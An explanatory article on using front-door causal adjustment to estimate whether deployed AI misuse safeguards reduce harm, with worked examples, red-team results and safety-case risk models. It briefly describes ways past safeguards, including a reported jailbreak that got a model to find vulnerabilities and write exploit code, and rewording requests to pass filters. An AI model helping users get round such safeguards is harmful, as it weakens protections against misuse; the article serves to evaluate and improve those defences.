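# Front-door adjustment for estimating whether a deployed AI safeguard reduces misuse when user intent is unmeasured

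## Safeguards, usage logs and hidden intent

Front-door adjustment is a statistical method for estimating the effect of one thing on another when an unrecorded factor influences both. It relies on a recorded event in between, through which the whole effect has to pass. AI safeguards are measures that developers place around a deployed model to reduce misuse. Developers log what users asked, what a filter flagged and what the model sent back. The logs do not record the user's intent, which affects both who meets a safeguard and whether harm follows. No published study appears to have applied front-door adjustment to an AI safeguard, so the safeguard examples are hypothetical, and the case for or against the method has to start from how developers describe their systems.

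### The path of one request

A user asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for help with an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a classifier scores the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction for potentially harmful requests or outputs and block the model from responding. A score above some threshold produces a flag, which marks content that looks harmful, whether or not any action is taken. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

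Products respond differently when a safeguard is triggered. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked cybersecurity request normally goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the app notifies the user. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. OpenAI holds some responses from its GPT-5.6 models while an additional automated check runs, then either releases them or tells the user that the content can't be shown. The term "withheld response" covers any response that the model refused to give or that a separate filter blocked or replaced.

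The user may now stop, reword the request, send it to a weaker model, apply for verified access or leave for another service. Rewording is weak evidence about intent, because OpenAI advises users whose permitted requests fail to try again with a narrower scope and a defensive aim, and an attacker can follow that advice as easily as a security engineer.

Repeated flags can lead a provider to suspend or ban an account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account can temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. A whole organization can lose access unless it supplies an identifier for each end user, in which case OpenAI may cut off only the individual user after human review and warnings. Anthropic warns, suspends or bans users. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans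 overturned. The number of bans is a poor measure of misuse because the company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions.

Much of this is recorded. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and by default they are kept for up to 30 days. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that an API customer gets back a stop reason of "refusal", usually a category such as cyber or biology, and a usage record of which models processed the turn. These fields may not give an accurate count of withheld responses. A classifier block and the model's own refusal carry the same stop reason, and the field that separates them can be empty. After one switch to the weaker model,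 later turns may go straight to that model with no marker in the response, in which case a count of markers is too low.

Logs are also incomplete, and the missing data are not random. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its monitoring logs for approved zero-retention customers. Anthropic plans to let some enterprise customers hold their monitoring data in their own cloud storage (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). On its consumer products, Anthropic removes chats from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes them, but it can keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). A sample of last year's conversations would therefore contain too many flagged ones. No log records what the user did with an answer outside the product or why they wanted it.

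### Notation and potential outcomes

Suppose a developer runs an extra check on some requests but not others. The unit of analysis is an account's first cybersecurity request in a given month.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safeguard exposure | Whether the unit was subject to the safeguard under study | 1 if the extra check covers the request, 0 if not |
| M | Mediator | A recorded event through which the safeguard is supposed to affect misuse | 1 if the user meets a withheld response |
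| Y | Misuse outcome | The harm-related event the safeguard should make rarer, for a stated unit and period | 1 if the account obtains working attack code within seven days |
| U | Intent | What the user is trying to achieve; not in the log | Breaking into a system, or defending one |
| X | Covariates | Recorded facts fixed before the safeguard acts | Account age, product, first message |

The example uses an extra check because Anthropic's classifiers run on every Fable 5 request. If A meant "a classifier read this request", A would equal 1 for every request, and the log would contain no requests with A = 0 for comparison. Any estimate of a safeguard's effect from logs requires that the safeguard cover only some of the traffic.

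Each request has two potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. Y(1) is the outcome if the extra check covers the request, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect for that request is Y(1) − Y(0). We can observe only one of the two outcomes, so we cannot observe this effect, but we can estimate averages. The average effect (ATE) is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all requests. The average effect on the exposed (ATT) is the same mean over requests with A = 1. A negative value means that the safeguard reduces misuse on average. The ATE and the ATT can differ greatly. For example, a check aimed at suspicious accounts may prevent much misuse there but would prevent almost none among other accounts. The ATT is the relevant effect for a developer deciding whether to keep the check where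 it now runs.

This notation assumes that one unit's exposure does not change another unit's outcome. Misuse can violate this assumption, because a person whom the check stops on one account may continue on another. Anthropic notes that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. If the second account counts as unexposed, part of the measured effect is just misuse that moved from one account to the other. Grouping linked accounts into one unit helps where the developer can find the links.

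### Why the simple comparison misleads

The obvious analysis takes the misuse rate among requests that met the safeguard and subtracts the rate among requests that did not. Adding and subtracting one term, E[Y(0) | A = 1], shows what that difference contains:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = ATT + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

The vertical bar means "among units with". The part in braces is the gap in misuse that would exist between the two groups even without the safeguard. It is zero if the groups are alike to begin with. Random assignment would make them alike on average, but deployed safeguards rarely produce such groups.

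Developers often apply safeguards to the accounts they consider risky. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, according to *Our Approach to User Safety*. OpenAI's additional checks can extend to every request from an account with many recent risky requests, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Such accounts would probably show more misuse than others with or without the safeguard. The term in braces is then positive, and a useful safeguard can look useless or even harmful. Comparisons between products have the same problem, because the strictest safeguards tend to be on the most capable models, which are also the most useful to attackers.

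Exempting some users from safeguards distorts the unexposed group, and an analyst may not know in which direction. Vetted security professionals in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme meet fewer classifier-based refusals. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. If these users seldom do harm, they make unsafeguarded traffic look safe and the safeguard look even worse. But their daily work includes malware analysis and hunting for vulnerabilities, so if the developer measures misuse by scanning text for attack techniques, much of this work will be counted as misuse and the safeguard will look better than it is.

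Users also partly choose their own exposure. When OpenAI's additional check slows a response, the user may see an option to retry with a faster, less capable model that does not use the check. An impatient programmer or someone who wants to avoid scrutiny might take it.

### Causal graphs and back-door adjustment

This problem is called confounding, which means that exposure and outcome are associated partly because something else influences both. Confounding makes P(Y | A = 1), the distribution of misuse among requests that were exposed to the safeguard, differ from P(Y | do(A = 1)), the distribution that would result from imposing the safeguard on every request. The second expression uses Judea Pearl's do-operator, which denotes intervention rather than observation, and its mean, E[Y | do(A = 1)], is the same quantity as E[Y(1)].

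A causal graph has an arrow for each direct influence of one variable on another, and no loops. In the basic graph for a safeguard, an arrow runs from A to M because the extra check changes whether the user gets a response, and another runs from M to Y because getting a response changes whether the account ends up with attack code. Arrows run from U to A and Y because intent affects both who meets the check and who goes on to do harm. Arrows also run from X to A, M and Y, and one runs from U to X because a user's purpose shapes their recorded history. The graph has no arrow directly from A to Y and none from U to M. Front-door adjustment depends on both omissions, but neither is obviously right for a classifier that reads what the user wrote.

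A back-door path is a route between A and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into A. The route from A back to U and on to Y is one, and it creates an association that has nothing to do with the safeguard's effect. Holding U fixed would close it. Back-door adjustment does this with recorded variables. If no member of X is a consequence of A, and holding X fixed closes every back-door path, then

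E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

The analyst groups requests that have the same covariates, takes the mean outcome at exposure level a within each group, and averages those means, weighting each by the group's share of all traffic. The ATE is the result for a = 1 minus the result for a = 0. The calculation also needs overlap, meaning that every group contains requests both with and without the safeguard.

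Adjusting for more covariates can make the estimate worse. The flag and the withheld response come after the safeguard acts, so holding either fixed would remove part of the effect being estimated. It can also create a false association. Suppose the extra check and a malicious purpose each make a flag more likely. Among flagged requests, those that did not go through the extra check then tend to come from users with worse intentions, because something other than the check had to trigger the flag. An analyst who uses only old, flagged conversations makes this mistake unintentionally, because the retention rules have already removed the unflagged ones.

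Hidden intent would not confound the estimate if software alone decided who gets the extra check, based on a count of recent risky requests, and the log recorded that count. Intent would then affect exposure only through the count, so adjusting for the count would block the back-door path. OpenAI's account-level trigger sounds close to this. But a strict rule gives every account with the same count the same exposure, so overlap fails. Exposure could vary among these accounts because of, for example, a reviewer's judgement or a user's switch to the faster model, but that variation may well depend on intent, and back-door adjustment would then fail again.

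### Detecting, stopping and reducing misuse

Confounding matters for some questions about a safeguard but hardly at all for others, such as whether its classifier detects harmful content. Testers can answer that question from labelled examples of text, without knowing what users intended. They compute precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists both among the tests of individual controls. Low precision can be deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on many requests it knows are probably benign, to reduce the risk of missing dangerous ones.

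Whether the safeguard stops a particular response depends on the whole system. A flag may lead only to human review. A jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards) may produce no flag. The model may also refuse a request that the classifier let through. Developers test the combined system by hiring people to attack it, among other methods the Forum describes. The answer also depends on what counts as stopping, since a user blocked on Fable 5 may still get a helpful reply from Opus 4.8.

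The safeguard's effect on misuse, Y, depends on what people do after they are blocked. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier to block the technique, which also flagged more harmless coding work. The classifier improved blocking, but on Anthropic's own evidence, a blocked attacker could have obtained the same material from another model, so the effect on misuse may have been close to zero.

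The Forum describes early attempts to model how much safeguards reduce risk compared with a baseline without mitigations. These models use test results and expert estimates of who the attackers are and how hard they will try, rather than observations of misuse with and without the safeguard.

Developers can judge a deployed safeguard in three main ways. They can measure how well it detects harmful content and resists attack. They can apply front-door adjustment to existing logs, provided the safeguard affects misuse only through some logged event and hidden intent does not confound that event. Or they can use random variation in whether the safeguard acts, which breaks the link between exposure and intent but leaves some traffic without the safeguard.

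## Judging a safeguard by what it detects and how well it resists attack

Developers mostly judge safeguards by how much harmful content a classifier catches and how much work it takes to get past the whole system. They can measure both directly without knowing what users intended. They can also test before release, without exposing the public to an unprotected model, and train the next classifier on whatever the last one missed. An estimate from logs arrives after the harm and depends on assumptions about hidden causes that developers can't fully check with the data. Supporters of this approach argue that a safeguard that catches nearly all harmful requests and takes weeks to defeat must reduce misuse, and that estimating by how much adds little.

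Some safeguards are hard to judge except by testing them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, covers five current practices: filtering the training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Filtering and further training change the model for every user, so a developer's logs will normally contain a comparison group only for monitoring and access control.

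### Agreement with a stronger classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest monitoring method, in which the model assesses its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

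Zhang and colleagues compared these assessments with those of a stronger prompted classifier, a language model instructed to do the same job. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures measure agreement between the two classifiers, so the 78% would equal recall only if the stronger classifier were always right. A well-disguised request that both miss doesn't lower the 78%. Such misses could happen often, because both classifiers are language models reading the same text, and neither has access to what the user does afterwards.

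Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose this rate is the share of conversations that self-assessment flags among those the stronger classifier passes. If the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 hypothetical conversations, self-assessment flags 780 of them, plus 990 of the other 99,000. Only 44% of its flags then match the stronger classifier's. If the stronger classifier flags just 100, the share falls to about 7%. A developer can accept that when a flag only puts a conversation in a queue for review, but hardly when it blocks a response.

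Live use produced evidence that doesn't depend on the stronger classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This is a good reason to use it, but it also means that Anthropic's earlier counts of misuse were too low by an unknown amount. A developer who compared detected misuse before and after introducing such a tool could see an increase even if actual misuse had fallen. Using similar models to produce the flag and to label the outcome would add another problem, because they would share errors.

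### Precision on live traffic

Testers choose what goes into a test set, so results may not carry over to what users send. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published on November 16 for an image classifier therefore includes an online evaluation as well as an offline one. The classifier is designed to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images that nobody has identified before. On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

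Precision is much easier to measure on live traffic than recall. Reviewers can measure precision by examining all or a sample of the flagged images, but to measure recall they would have to find the unflagged abusive images among an enormous number of harmless ones. Running a new classifier on the same traffic as the old one helps somewhat, because it shows whether the new one finds as much, but both may miss the same images.

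Labelled test sets give a figure for recall, but it depends on what they contain. OpenAI had access to material from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, against 84.5–90.3% for the other reported racial groups. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible, and note that nobody can tell whether other companies' classifiers do better, because those companies publish no such cards. With a gap this wide, average recall on live traffic could differ a good deal from that on the test set because the mix of images is different.

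Figures from different companies are hard to compare, as early partners' results show. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The classifier didn't necessarily do worse at invideo AI, because the 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a ban depends on a company's rules as well as on whether the flag was right.

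OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abusive material, point people towards help and pause their access for 24 hours. A precise trigger would keep the company from pausing the wrong accounts, but OpenAI would still not know whether the people it warned had sought help, given up or gone elsewhere.

### Threat reports and account bans

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Such cases are valuable evidence of what attackers try and how they use the model. They do not show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from those it had detected. In its cyber cases, Anthropic also tries to judge how much speed, scale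 and depth the attackers gained from AI. Answering that causal question requires knowing what the same attackers would have managed without AI, which nobody observed.

Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Fable's stricter safeguards could explain this, but so could attackers preferring cheaper or less guarded models, having less time with the newer ones, or escaping detection there.

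Ban counts have a similar weakness. The number of accounts a company bans for misuse is roughly the number of misusing accounts times the share it detects, plus the accounts it bans by mistake. Bans therefore go up when misuse grows, when detection improves, and when banned people open new accounts that are also banned. To estimate how much misuse Anthropic's 11.4 million bans prevented, someone would have to estimate what those accounts would have done if they had not been banned.

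### From attack effort to a risk estimate

Red teaming, in which people attack a system on the developer's behalf, measures resistance. Anthropic relied on it in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) to support its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a public challenge, 339 people got past earlier versions of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. The answers they extracted were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, though probably in large part because participants moved on once an answer passed. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and were meant to produce fewer false positives.

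Fifty hours may be a lot or very little, depending on who is attacking and what they want. Anthropic said it could not confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic harm, so it settled for a qualitative standard of putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants a firmer standard, and argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers could make transparent release decisions if they had thresholds linking measured resistance to a level of risk.

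*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI staff helped to write, proposes a way to do this. It sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not push the expected harm from misuse above some threshold. The assumed attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

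The developer has experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many each member gets answered over time. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. The developer combines these results into a curve showing how long an attacker would need to get any given number of requests answered.

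An uplift model turns the curve into an estimate of risk. In slightly simplified notation,

Risk = N · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. Only p(t) changes. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with none.

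The red team's results enter through p(t). If an attacker would make Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. Call the extra time needed to evade the safeguards e(r). Then

p_guarded(r/Q + e(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and could get two a day from an assistant without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker's chance of success after 50 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without them.

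The table gives invented chances of success that fit this example, for 100 attempts a year. Half of the attackers give up after 20 days and half after 50.

| | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 20 days | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of success after 50 days | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes in a year | 1.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

The unguarded assistant adds 5.5 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 1, so the safeguards prevent 4.5. The developer has estimated this causal effect without any logs.

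After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, perhaps with help from a programme that pays outsiders to report them. When the estimated risk climbs towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a technique that defeated the safeguards on every request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was enough time to respond. They accept that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open how to handle harms that unfold too fast for a one-month response.

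### What the uplift model assumes about attackers

Only one input, the evasion time e(r), comes from attacking the safeguards. Experts supply the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success without an assistant and the time attackers are willing to spend. Tests of the model's capabilities supply the rest. Continued red teaming after release updates e(r) but doesn't change the experts' figures.

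The model has to use those figures to represent how people react when a safeguard stops them. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so in the model safeguards deter nobody from trying. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant, but take longer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

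The result can be quite sensitive to these assumptions. In the invented example, suppose that attackers who would have stopped after 20 days carry on to 50 because they have already got some answers and feel close. Each of the 100 attempts then has a 4% chance of success, which makes four successes a year instead of 2.5. The added risk rises from 1 to 2.5, although the red team's findings are the same. The formula can also understate the risk. If evasion takes long enough, attackers' calculated chance of success is lower with the guarded assistant than with none, because the calculation includes months of evasion when they could have turned to a textbook or another model. The safeguards then appear to make the world safer than if the assistant had never existed. A developer who notices this problem can correct it by never letting the guarded chance fall below the chance with no assistant.

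The chance of success with no assistant also depends on what other tools and AI models offer. Anthropic takes these alternatives into account in a draft scale for rating techniques that get past its cyber safeguards. One of its examples is a technique that leads a model to the software flaw Log4Shell. For the same model behavior, the technique would have rated as more severe in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, and rates zero now that every scanner detects it.

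A developer's logs might show that most blocked users stop and a few try forty more times. But those few probably had different intentions from the start, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the others would do if the barrier were weaker or stronger. The input missing from the uplift model is therefore itself a causal quantity, and unmeasured intent confounds estimates of it too.

### Misuse that is too rare to show up in logs

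For catastrophic misuse, a developer may have nothing better than the uplift model. An error at Anthropic suggests why. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human turn from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

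This is weak evidence about whether the filters are needed, because contractors differ from the public and a scan can miss cases. Anthropic thought that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. But the result does show why the filters' effect is hard to measure. There were no known cases among the 133 million unfiltered chats, so comparing them with filtered chats could not have shown a reduction.

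Better methods would not fix this, because there are too few events. Suppose one account in ten million would carry out some catastrophic misuse, and a safeguard halves that rate. Even if accounts were assigned to the safeguard at random, a developer would need about 470 million in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would also have to leave half of the accounts without the safeguard, which no responsible developer would do when the harm could be that severe.

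Much misuse is far more common than that. If one account in a thousand would obtain working attack code within a week without a safeguard, and the safeguard halved that rate, the same calculation gives about 47,000 accounts in each group. A company that bans millions of accounts in six months has enough traffic to fill both groups. But unless it assigns the safeguard at random, it lacks a group of unexposed accounts whose users have the same intentions as the users of exposed accounts.

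## The front-door criterion and the case for using it

Front-door adjustment splits the safeguard's effect on misuse into two links and estimates each from the log. The first link is the effect of exposure to the safeguard on whether a response is withheld, and the second is the effect of withholding a response on misuse. Hidden intent distorts a direct comparison of exposed and unexposed requests, but under certain conditions it distorts neither of these estimates, so the method does not need a comparison group with the same intentions.

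### Smoking, tar and lung cancer

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) illustrates the method with smoking. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, but the tobacco industry resisted regulation around 1970 by suggesting that a gene might cause the cancer and also create a craving for nicotine. Back-door adjustment could not settle the matter because nobody had measured the gene. Pearl proposed using the amount of tar in people's lungs. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke, then data on smoking, tar and cancer are enough to work out the effect of smoking on cancer.

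The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives deliberately unrealistic figures for this example to show how badly a raw comparison can mislead, and Khamseh works through them for students in *Methods for Causal Inference*. About 15% of smokers have cancer, against 90.25% of non-smokers, so smoking seems to protect people. But 95% of smokers have tar deposits, against 5% of non-smokers. Among smokers, the cancer rate is 15% with tar and 10% without it. Among non-smokers, it is 95% with tar and 90% without it. If the front-door conditions hold, tar adds five percentage points to the risk of cancer. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 90 points, so it adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to the risk. Cancer would affect 54.75% of people if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did.

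In the notation for safeguards, M satisfies Pearl's front-door criterion if

1. M lies on every directed path from A to Y (a path that follows the arrows all the way),
2. no back-door path from A to M is open, and
3. A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

Given the covariates X, the basic safeguard graph meets these conditions because it has no direct arrow from A to Y and none from U to M.

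### Deriving the formula

The first step is to find the effect of A on M. Apart from routes through X, the only back-door path between them is A ← U → Y ← M. Two arrows meet at Y, and a path is closed at such a point unless the analyst holds that variable, or one of its consequences, fixed. Exposed and unexposed requests therefore differ in how often the system withholds a response only because of the safeguard, and the analyst can read the effect directly from the log:

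P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a)

The second step is to find the effect of M on Y. Here a back-door path is open, M ← A ← U → Y. Exposed requests get more withheld responses and also come from users with worse intentions, so withheld responses go disproportionately to people who were more likely to do harm anyway. Holding A fixed closes the path. The analyst can apply the back-door formula with exposure as the covariate:

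E[Y | do(m)] = Σₐ′ E[Y | m, a′] P(a′)

If exposure affects misuse only through M, the misuse rate under a given exposure is the average of these rates, weighted by how often that exposure produces each value of M. This gives the front-door formula:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ E[Y | m, a′] P(a′)

In the formula, a is the exposure level the developer imagines imposing on every request, and a′ ranges over the exposure levels that requests actually had. The formula averages over a′ to restore the mix of intentions in the whole population.

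Pearl first gave a more algebraic proof, which shows how intent drops out. If the log recorded U, the analyst could calculate

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₘ P(m | a) Σᵤ E[Y | m, u] P(u)

The overall mix of intentions, P(u), is the average of the mixes at each exposure level, Σₐ′ P(u | a′) P(a′). Among requests with the same exposure, intent is unrelated to whether the system withheld the response, so P(u | a′) equals P(u | m, a′). Averaging E[Y | m, u] over that mix gives E[Y | m, a′], the misuse rate in one cell of the log, so the formula no longer contains u.

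Pearl pointed out that the front-door formula is an exception to the usual rule against adjusting for anything the treatment affects. The formula combines the effect of the treatment on M with the effect of M on the outcome, rather than comparing exposed with unexposed requests at a fixed value of M.

The second step also requires us to imagine forcing M to a value, which can be odd when M is tar. *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (Bartels, 2026) derives the same formula using only an intervention on the treatment. Forcing M to a value is less strange for a safeguard, since a developer could in principle withhold every response.

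### Covariates and assumptions

Real requests differ in ways that affect both withholding and misuse, such as the product or the content of the first message. If the log records these covariates, the analyst can apply the formula among requests with the same X and average the results:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₓ P(x) Σₘ P(m | a, x) Σₐ′ E[Y | m, a′, x] P(a′ | x)

Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, state four assumptions under which this holds. In the terms used for safeguards, they are:

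| Assumption | Formal statement | What it requires of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M = M(a) when A = a, and Y = Y(m) when M = m | The recorded events are the ones that exposure and withholding would produce |
| Unconfounded mediator | M(a) is independent of A given X, and Y(m) is independent of M given A and X | No unrecorded cause links exposure to withholding, or withholding to misuse |
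| Complete mediation | Y(a, m) = Y(m) | Once M is fixed, exposure makes no further difference to misuse |
| Overlap | P(a given x) and P(m given a, x) are positive | Every combination of exposure and withholding occurs among comparable requests |

The consistency assumption can fail when M groups different kinds of response together. A refusal and an answer from a weaker model can both count as withheld responses, but they may help an attacker to different degrees. If the mix of the two differs between exposed and unexposed requests, "withheld" means different things in the two groups, and the developer should give M more than two values.

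Overlap requires that the system sometimes withhold responses to unexposed requests too. This can happen because the model refuses some requests itself. If it never happened, the log would contain no cases of M = 1 with A = 0, and the analyst could not calculate the ATE without further assumptions. The effect on the exposed would survive, as its formula shows:

ATT = E[Y | A = 1] − Σₓ P(x | A = 1) Σₘ P(m | A = 0, x) E[Y | m, A = 1, x]

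The second term estimates how much misuse exposed users would have committed without the safeguard. It combines the withholding rates of unexposed requests with the misuse rates of exposed users. If unexposed requests were always answered, the term would use only the exposed requests that were also answered. A developer could still estimate what it needs to decide whether to keep a check where it now runs, provided that some exposed requests of every kind are answered.

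The three graphical conditions are sufficient, but Wu and Robeva (2026) proved in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that only complete mediation is necessary for the formula to hold throughout a graph. If the safeguard's whole effect bypasses M, the formula can give the same misuse rate with and without the safeguard, however large the real effect is. The other two conditions can fail in some graphs without invalidating the formula. However, if intent affects withholding directly, Wu and Robeva's weaker criterion also fails, because holding M fixed then links exposure to intent.

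Statisticians doubted from the start that many real problems would qualify. In the discussion printed with Pearl's paper, D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth accepted the mathematics but expected that analysts could rarely be confident that the hidden cause had no direct effect on the mediator. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected that smokers might live in cities and breathe in more tar from pollution, which would give smoking and tar a common cause. Pearl replied that his graph visibly ruled this out by omitting the link, and that it showed six assumptions, only one of which his text had mentioned.

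Paul Rosenbaum offered a medical counterexample. In a randomized trial of clofibrate, a drug for lowering blood fats, 15% of patients who took their assigned clofibrate died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. A front-door analysis using the amount taken as the mediator would suggest that the drug saved lives. But in the placebo group, the rates were 15% and 28%, and total mortality was similar in both arms. Patients who took their pills evidently differed from those who did not. Pearl answered that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph, since an unrecorded trait affected both taking the drug and survival. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the trial had a placebo group to expose the mistake, and a developer with only logs would need another way to find it.

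### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a developer logs 10,000 requests, one per user, and half of the users have harmful intent. An extra check covers 80% of requests from harmful users and 20% of requests from the others, perhaps because it targets accounts with a suspicious history. The system withholds 60% of responses when the extra check is applied and 20% when it is not, regardless of intent. Harmful users go on to commit misuse in 50% of cases if they get an answer and 10% if they do not. For the other users, whose requests can also end in some recorded harm, the rates are 10% and 2%.

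Exposure divides the requests equally. The exposed group contains 4,000 harmful users and 1,000 others, and the unexposed group contains 1,000 harmful users and 4,000 others. Among exposed requests, 2,000 get an answer, 1,600 from harmful users and 400 from others. These lead to 1,600 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.1 = 840 cases of misuse. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the log, which contains no column for intent:

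| Exposure | Response | Requests | Cases of misuse | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Answered | 2,000 | 840 | 42% |
| Exposed | Withheld | 3,000 | 252 | 8.4% |
| Unexposed | Answered | 4,000 | 720 | 18% |
| Unexposed | Withheld | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

The raw comparison makes the safeguard look harmful. Misuse follows 1,092 of the 5,000 exposed requests (21.8%) and 756 of the 5,000 unexposed ones (15.1%), a difference of 6.7 points. Exposed users still have the higher misuse rate when we compare only requests that were answered, or only those that were not, because more of them meant harm.

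The front-door estimate starts with the effect of exposure on withholding. Exposure raises the share of withheld responses from 20% to 60%.

Next comes the effect of withholding on misuse. Half of the requests had each exposure level, so the rates in the log get equal weight:

- If every request got an answer: 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 18% = 30%
- If the system withheld every response: 0.5 × 8.4% + 0.5 × 3.6% = 6%

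Withholding therefore reduces misuse by 24 percentage points. Without adjusting for exposure, the analyst would compare a misuse rate of 26% among answered requests with 7.2% among withheld ones and find a reduction of 18.8 points.

Finally, the analyst weights the 30% and the 6% by how often each exposure level leads to an answer or a withheld response:

- With the safeguard on every request: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 6% = 15.6%
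- With the safeguard on no request: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 6% = 25.2%

The safeguard reduces misuse by 9.6 points. Since M has only two values, multiplying the effects along the two links gives the same result, 0.4 × 24 = 9.6.

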